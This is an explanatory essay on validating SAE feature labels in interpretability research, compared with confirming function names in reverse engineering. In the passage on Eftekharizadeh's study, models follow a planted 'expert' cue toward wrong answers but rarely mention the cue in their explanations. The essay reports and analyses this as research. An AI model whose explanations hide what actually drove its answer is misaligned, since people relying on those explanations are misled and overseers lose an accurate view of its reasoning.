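The paper describes the models' lead on known algorithms as statistically significant but gives a p-value of 0.4, which is far from significant. This may be a misprint for 0.04, but we can't rely on the test either way, because there were only 13 functions and the lead amounts to two or three of them. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, so newer ones may well do better.

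The pattern makes sense. A known algorithm has a public definition that probably appears many times in a model's training data. The purpose of a custom function often depends on its callers, but the renaming tool gave the model the code of only one function at a time.

About a third of the names participants chose were wrong, even by this lenient standard. But they had no debugger and couldn't run the programs, so they couldn't fully confirm any name. A confirmed name has also survived tests of the function's behaviour, so it should be wrong much less often, though this study can't show how much less.

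Basque and colleagues also graded each participant's written explanation of the program. People who added more names, types and comments themselves understood the program better, but the number the language model added made no measurable difference. The researchers suggest that choosing a name forces an analyst to commit to a hypothesis. Alternatively, people who already understand a program may find it easier to name things.

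Wrong suggestions from the model could mislead participants and waste their time. Three participants reported a memory error that didn't exist after the model suggested it, and each spent more than three times as long as average on the function in question.

### What a wrong name does to readers

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (*The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, 2026) tested how names affect readers by asking 50 computer science undergraduates to work out what short functions return for a given input. Some students saw a function with its original variable names, some with meaningless names, and some with misleading names taken from other real programs. In one misleading version, a function that calculates a number sequence was renamed `smoothArea`. The table shows how often the students gave the right output.

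| Names in the code | JavaScript | Python | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43% | 38% | 40% |
| Meaningless | 21% | 53% | 39% |
| Misleading | 26% | 50% | 38% |

Misleading names lowered overall accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell in JavaScript, but a rise in Python offset most of that fall. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Python's original names may have encouraged false assumptions. But each figure for a single language comes from only 47 to 67 answers, so chance could explain much of the difference.

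The response times are more informative. When the names were misleading, correct answers took longer than incorrect ones in both languages, while in most other versions of the code correct answers tended to be faster. This is what we'd expect if students who answered quickly trusted the names and slower ones traced the code.

Predicting a function's exact output requires tracing at least some of its code, so the task probably understates the harm of a wrong name. An analyst who sees `smoothArea` in a caller may never open the function. Language models can be misled even when they do read the code. Guzmán Lorenzo found that Claude kept wrong names even though its comments described the operations correctly.

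A reader who doubts a function's name can open the function and trace it, but checking a feature label usually requires new experiments. The researcher who publishes the label should therefore do more of the checking beforehand.

### Rival explanations of a feature label

A check is useful if it can distinguish the label from some other explanation of the same evidence. *Case Study*, an undated web page that grades SAE features against criteria from several sciences, uses the example of a feature labelled "deception". The texts that suggested the label might also fit "formal language with negation" or "long sentences". To rule these out, a researcher would need to test the feature on sarcasm, fiction and other text that resembles deception. *Case Study* says researchers rarely do this, which is now partly out of date, since Ma and colleagues tested hundreds of supposed reasoning features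 in this way.

The table lists rival explanations for the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature.

| Rival explanation | How it would account for the results | Check that can exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Surface wording | The feature responds to the words "Golden Gate" | Describe the bridge without those words, and use the words about something else |
| Mere correlation | The feature fires on texts about the bridge, but later layers ignore it | Remove its natural value, and restore that value after damaging an earlier layer |
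| Backup pathway | Removing the feature does little because another part does the same job | Remove the likely substitutes too, or test whether restoring the feature repairs the damage |
| Extreme value | Only values far above the natural range make the model write about the bridge | Install a value from another real input |
| Any edit would do | The output changes because the researcher disturbed the model | Make an equally large edit with a control direction |
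| Artefact of the SAE | One training run happened to produce this direction | Retrain the SAE from different starting weights |

A backup pathway can make a correct label look wrong, and removing the feature again on more texts wouldn't reveal the backup. The other explanations can lead us to accept a wrong label.

### How evidence adds up

We can measure the strength of a test by how much more likely a correct label is to pass it than a wrong one:

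strength = chance that a correct label passes / chance that a wrong label passes

odds after testing = odds before testing × strength of each test, given the results of the earlier ones

Suppose a correct label always passes a test, and a wrong label passes it 20 percent of the time. The test's strength is 1 / 0.2, or 5 to 1. If three such tests are independent, a wrong label passes all of them 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of the time, and their combined strength is 125 to 1. A label that started with a 20 percent chance of being correct, or odds of 1 to 4, would have odds of about 31 to 1, or a 97 percent chance, after passing all three.

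Suppose that wrong labels pass the tests only because of a single confound, meaning some other property that produces the expected results. For example, all three tests might use texts containing "Golden Gate". If the feature responds only to that phrase, it will fire on the chosen texts, removing it will make "Bridge" less likely as the next word, and steering with it may produce the phrase. A wrong label then passes all three tests or none of them, so their combined strength is only 5 to 1. The same label would end with odds of 5 to 4 of being correct, or a probability of 56 percent.

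A confound can do nearly as much damage even if it affects few labels. Suppose 10 percent of wrong labels have the confound and pass every test. The other 90 percent pass each test one time in nine, independently, so wrong labels as a whole still pass each test 20 percent of the time. But now:

chance that a wrong label passes all three = 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

The combined strength is about 10 to 1, and no number of further tests with the same confound can raise it above that. One test that excludes the confound could raise it to about 810 to 1. If every confounded label fails that test, only about 0.12 percent of wrong labels remain, even if all the other wrong labels pass.

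These probabilities are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. But they show why a researcher who has run three tests should think about what could have produced all three results before running a fourth.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes a real case in which several kinds of favourable evidence were not enough. The experiment gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, this cue made that wrong answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common. When the models explained their answers, they rarely gave the expert's opinion as a reason. Three of the four tested did so in at most 1.8 percent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent.

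Eftekharizadeh tried three common kinds of evidence for whether the model still uses the cue when it writes the explanation: finding a few components that account for most of an effect, copying activity from the answering run into the explaining run, and finding a direction that predicts which answer the cue named. Each result looked favourable, but none passed its control in the three main models.

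In the strongest case, the direction predicted the cue almost perfectly, and editing it had the largest effect in the study. It also clearly beat a random direction with matching geometry. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the record of which cue went with which question and fitted a new direction in the same way. This direction should have contained nothing about the cue, but it reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. The standard therefore counts only the excess:

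specific effect = effect of the tested edit − effect of the control edit

If the tested edit moves the output by 10 points and the scrambled edit moves it by 7, only the 3-point difference can count as evidence about the cue.

### A minimum set of evidence

No research group has proposed exactly the following set. It is an inference from the ways that labels have failed in experiments.

1. Chosen inputs support the label in both directions. The feature fires when the concept appears in new wording, and stays off when similar wording appears without the concept. The researcher also reports the activation threshold and how often the feature fires wrongly on ordinary text.
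2. The feature's connections fit the label. Its strongest active inputs lead back to tokens that indicate the concept, and its outputs lead to tokens or features that the concept should affect.
3. Installing the feature's natural value in a matched input produces the expected behaviour, and removing it reduces that behaviour, in both cases by clearly more than a control edit does. If removal does little, the researcher tests for a backup.
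4. At least one new prediction comes true. The researcher writes it down before the test and chooses it so that the main rival labels predict something else.
5. The feature reappears when researchers retrain the SAE from different starting weights.

The first four correspond roughly to what confirms a function name. Callers and data references show when a function runs and what data it works on. Running or altering the program shows what the function computes and how other code uses the result. Confirming a function name doesn't require the fifth, because the function is at the same address in every copy of the file.

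To test the "Golden Gate Bridge" label, a researcher might copy the feature's value from a text about that bridge into a matched text about the Brooklyn Bridge. The researcher might predict that the model will become more likely to place the bridge in San Francisco, but no more likely to mention Alcatraz. If the feature responds only to the phrase "Golden Gate", the city may not change. Alcatraz should also become more likely if the feature represents San Francisco landmarks in general. A similar prediction about a fourth game would have shown that the label "Donkey Kong transistor" was wrong.

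The five items are worth combining only if they don't share a confound. The researcher should use different texts for each item and keep the person judging one result from seeing the others. Dunefsky and colleagues kept evidence separate in this way when they labelled features by their connections before looking at any text.

A feature that fails one item may still warrant a narrower label that describes only when it fires, as with the unknown-entity feature that Che and Li tested.

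Strong results for a group of features don't confirm each feature's label. Che and Li's agreement features did well in the swap tests, but only as a set of 147, and some of those could be mislabeled without changing the scores much.

### Whether the feature comes back

The random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tests how much this matters, using SAEs that differ only in their seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) does the same with 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varies the amount of training data instead. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) varies the SAE's size and the kind of text it is trained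 on.

All of them needed a rule for deciding when two features match. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after each is scaled to length 1. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. They counted a pair as the same feature only if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7. That threshold allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, so even matched features can differ noticeably.

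| Study | What differed between the SAEs | Features with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed (Pythia-160M, about 33,000 features) | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed (Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 features) | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Seed (GPT-2, about 16,000 features) | About 75% on average |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 million or 500 million training tokens (Gemma-2-2B) | 29% |
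| Peng and colleagues | Size: about 4,000 features, compared with five larger SAEs | About 70% matched in all five |
| Peng and colleagues | Kind of training text | 26–59% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because the models, SAE designs and matching rules differ. For instance, Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. But in every study some features reappeared and others didn't, so a researcher has to check whether the particular feature reappears.

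A good score for the label can't replace this check. One of Paulo and Belrose's features had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and a language model using this label could tell with 86.5 percent accuracy whether a text activated the feature. Yet the feature's counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a completely different label. Features that appeared in more SAEs had better-scoring labels on average, but even with nine SAEs, about 35 percent of features appeared in only one.

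Standard measures of SAE quality can be misleading in the same way. An SAE that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2 percent of its features had a strict match in the larger-data SAE. Automatic label scores were sometimes higher with less data.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each individual feature comes back:

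recurrence = retrained SAEs with a matching feature / all retrained SAEs

Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones, which recurred in at most 5 percent of runs, tended to respond to capital letters, punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them also harmed the model's predictions less than removing stable features, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features fire less often.

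Because of this split, only three retrained SAEs would be needed to separate most stable features from most unstable ones. A feature with a 5 percent chance of recurring in any one retrained SAE would appear in all three about 1 time in 8,000, while a feature with a 95 percent chance would do so about 86 percent of the time. A feature in between could still pass by luck.

The retrained SAEs need different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public GemmaScope collection started from the same seed. Matches between those SAEs may therefore make their features look more stable than they are.

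A feature that doesn't recur in another run isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs lie in much the same subspace, a smaller set of directions within the model's activity. Each SAE seems to divide that subspace differently. For example, a direction that combines three perpendicular features equally has a similarity of 0.58 with each of them, so it matches none of them under the 0.7 rule.

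Recurrence also can't show that a label is right. If the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature really responded to the phrase "Golden Gate", every retrained SAE might find the same phrase detector, and researchers might give it the same wrong label each time.

### How the set compares with published standards

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes rules for what a paper should disclose when it makes a causal claim, such as that a feature produces a behaviour. The paper should say in its abstract that the claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. It should list its assumptions in a numbered section, explain how to test them or what would count against them, and say how the conclusions would change if they failed.

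Their slogan is "Validation is not identification". Validating an explanation shows that it fits the results, but identifying it also requires ruling out the other explanations that fit them. Successful steering, for instance, shows that a feature can affect behaviour, but not that the feature is one of the model's basic parts or that it can't be split further.

Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. They report the same result for a larger set of 30, but the people who coded those papers saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, which would rarely reveal whether a paper has such a section. The ten-paper audit is better evidence, though Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them.

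The minimum set meets these rules only if the researcher also states its assumptions. Two of these are that swapping a feature's value doesn't open a hidden route through the network, and that the matched inputs differ in nothing else that affects the result. But a paper could follow all of Lin and Liu's rules and still contain a poorly supported label, as long as it disclosed the weaknesses, so researchers need the tests as well as the disclosure.

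Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims into three levels in another paper titled *Position*. An associational claim is that two things occur together, an interventional claim is about what happens on average when a researcher changes one of them, and a counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in one particular case. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings, since a word like "encodes" can be read at several levels.

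Under their classification, a label that predicts when a feature fires has evidence of association. Installing and removing the feature adds evidence from intervention. Counterfactual evidence is harder to get, because saying that a feature was necessary for one answer requires deciding what else to hold fixed. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with the feature removed, but if later layers compensate, the result depends on whether the researcher lets them adjust or holds them fixed.

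Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to state which explanations their evidence can't distinguish, which would be a useful addition to the minimum set. If nobody has tested the feature on Alcatraz, for example, the label could read "Golden Gate Bridge, or possibly San Francisco landmarks". A cautious analyst similarly chooses `padded_table_create` when the evidence for `bmp_create` is incomplete.

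Eftekharizadeh's standard is stricter about controls than the minimum set. If the researcher searched through thousands of features to find this one, the control should go through the same search, and a comparison with features that fire equally often would not be enough. The researcher could shuffle which texts count as being about the bridge, pick the feature that best fits the shuffled texts, and run the same swaps with it. The researcher also has to measure how much each of the two edits changes the residual stream, and the amounts need to be similar.

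The standard also requires researchers to choose the layer, the controls and the rules for judging the result before they look at the final test data. Predicting the result in advance helps, but a researcher who tries ten layers and reports only the one that worked still makes the result look stronger than it is.

One of Eftekharizadeh's results shows that passing a control may not be enough to establish a claim. A fourth model met the criterion on one measure, but the tested and control edits differed in size. Changing the cue also changed whether the cue agreed with the model's answer, so the model might have responded to that agreement instead. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass and both problems without changing the criterion afterwards. A failed control also calls for caution, because it shows only that the experiment didn't establish the claim.

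### Where a feature begins and ends

A function name refers to something better defined than a feature label does, even when the label has all of this evidence. `sub_401580` starts at a fixed address, and the processor's rules determine exactly what each of its instructions does. Inlining and merging can blur the boundaries between the programmer's original functions, but two analysts who disagree about a name can still look at the same instructions.

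Two researchers using different SAEs may not be looking at the same feature. One SAE might have a single feature for famous bridges, while a larger one has separate features for individual bridges, such as the Golden Gate Bridge and the Brooklyn Bridge. The labels in both SAEs could be correct, and no experiment on a feature from one would show that the other had divided the model's activity wrongly.

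Joshi and colleagues attribute this to SAE training, which rewards rebuilding the model's activity from few active features. Several quite different sets of features may do this almost equally well, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the SAE has found the only correct set. *Case Study* makes the same point by observing that an SAE constructs the features that researchers then use it to measure.

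Peng and colleagues give the best argument that the model has natural boundaries for SAEs to find. They assume every vector in the model is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a long fixed list, and that the inputs cover enough combinations of these features. They prove that any shorter list that describes the same vectors exactly must use at least twice as many features for some inputs.

Their example is someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. To describe a tree alone, they need a second word meaning "without the pavement", so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better. According to the theory, SAEs should find the most common atomic features first and add rarer ones as they grow. A broad feature that splits into narrower ones in a medium-sized SAE should return in a large enough one. Peng and colleagues found some cases of this,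 and the matches in their table rows also fit the theory.

However, the experiments used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so the results may not carry over to the middle layers of a chatbot. The proof also assumes an exact description of a model's activity, while real SAEs reconstruct that activity only approximately. Some variables may also have no natural pieces. For example, a curve can face any direction, so whether a network needs ten curve detectors or twenty depends partly on how finely the researcher divides the circle.

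Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way of dividing up a model's activity rather than a complete list of the features it "truly" uses. The common features that keep reappearing across retrained SAEs may be closer to real parts of the model than that conclusion suggests. For now, a well-tested label is a claim about a particular direction in a particular layer. Retraining can show that other SAEs find nearly the same direction, but not that the model uses it as a separate variable.
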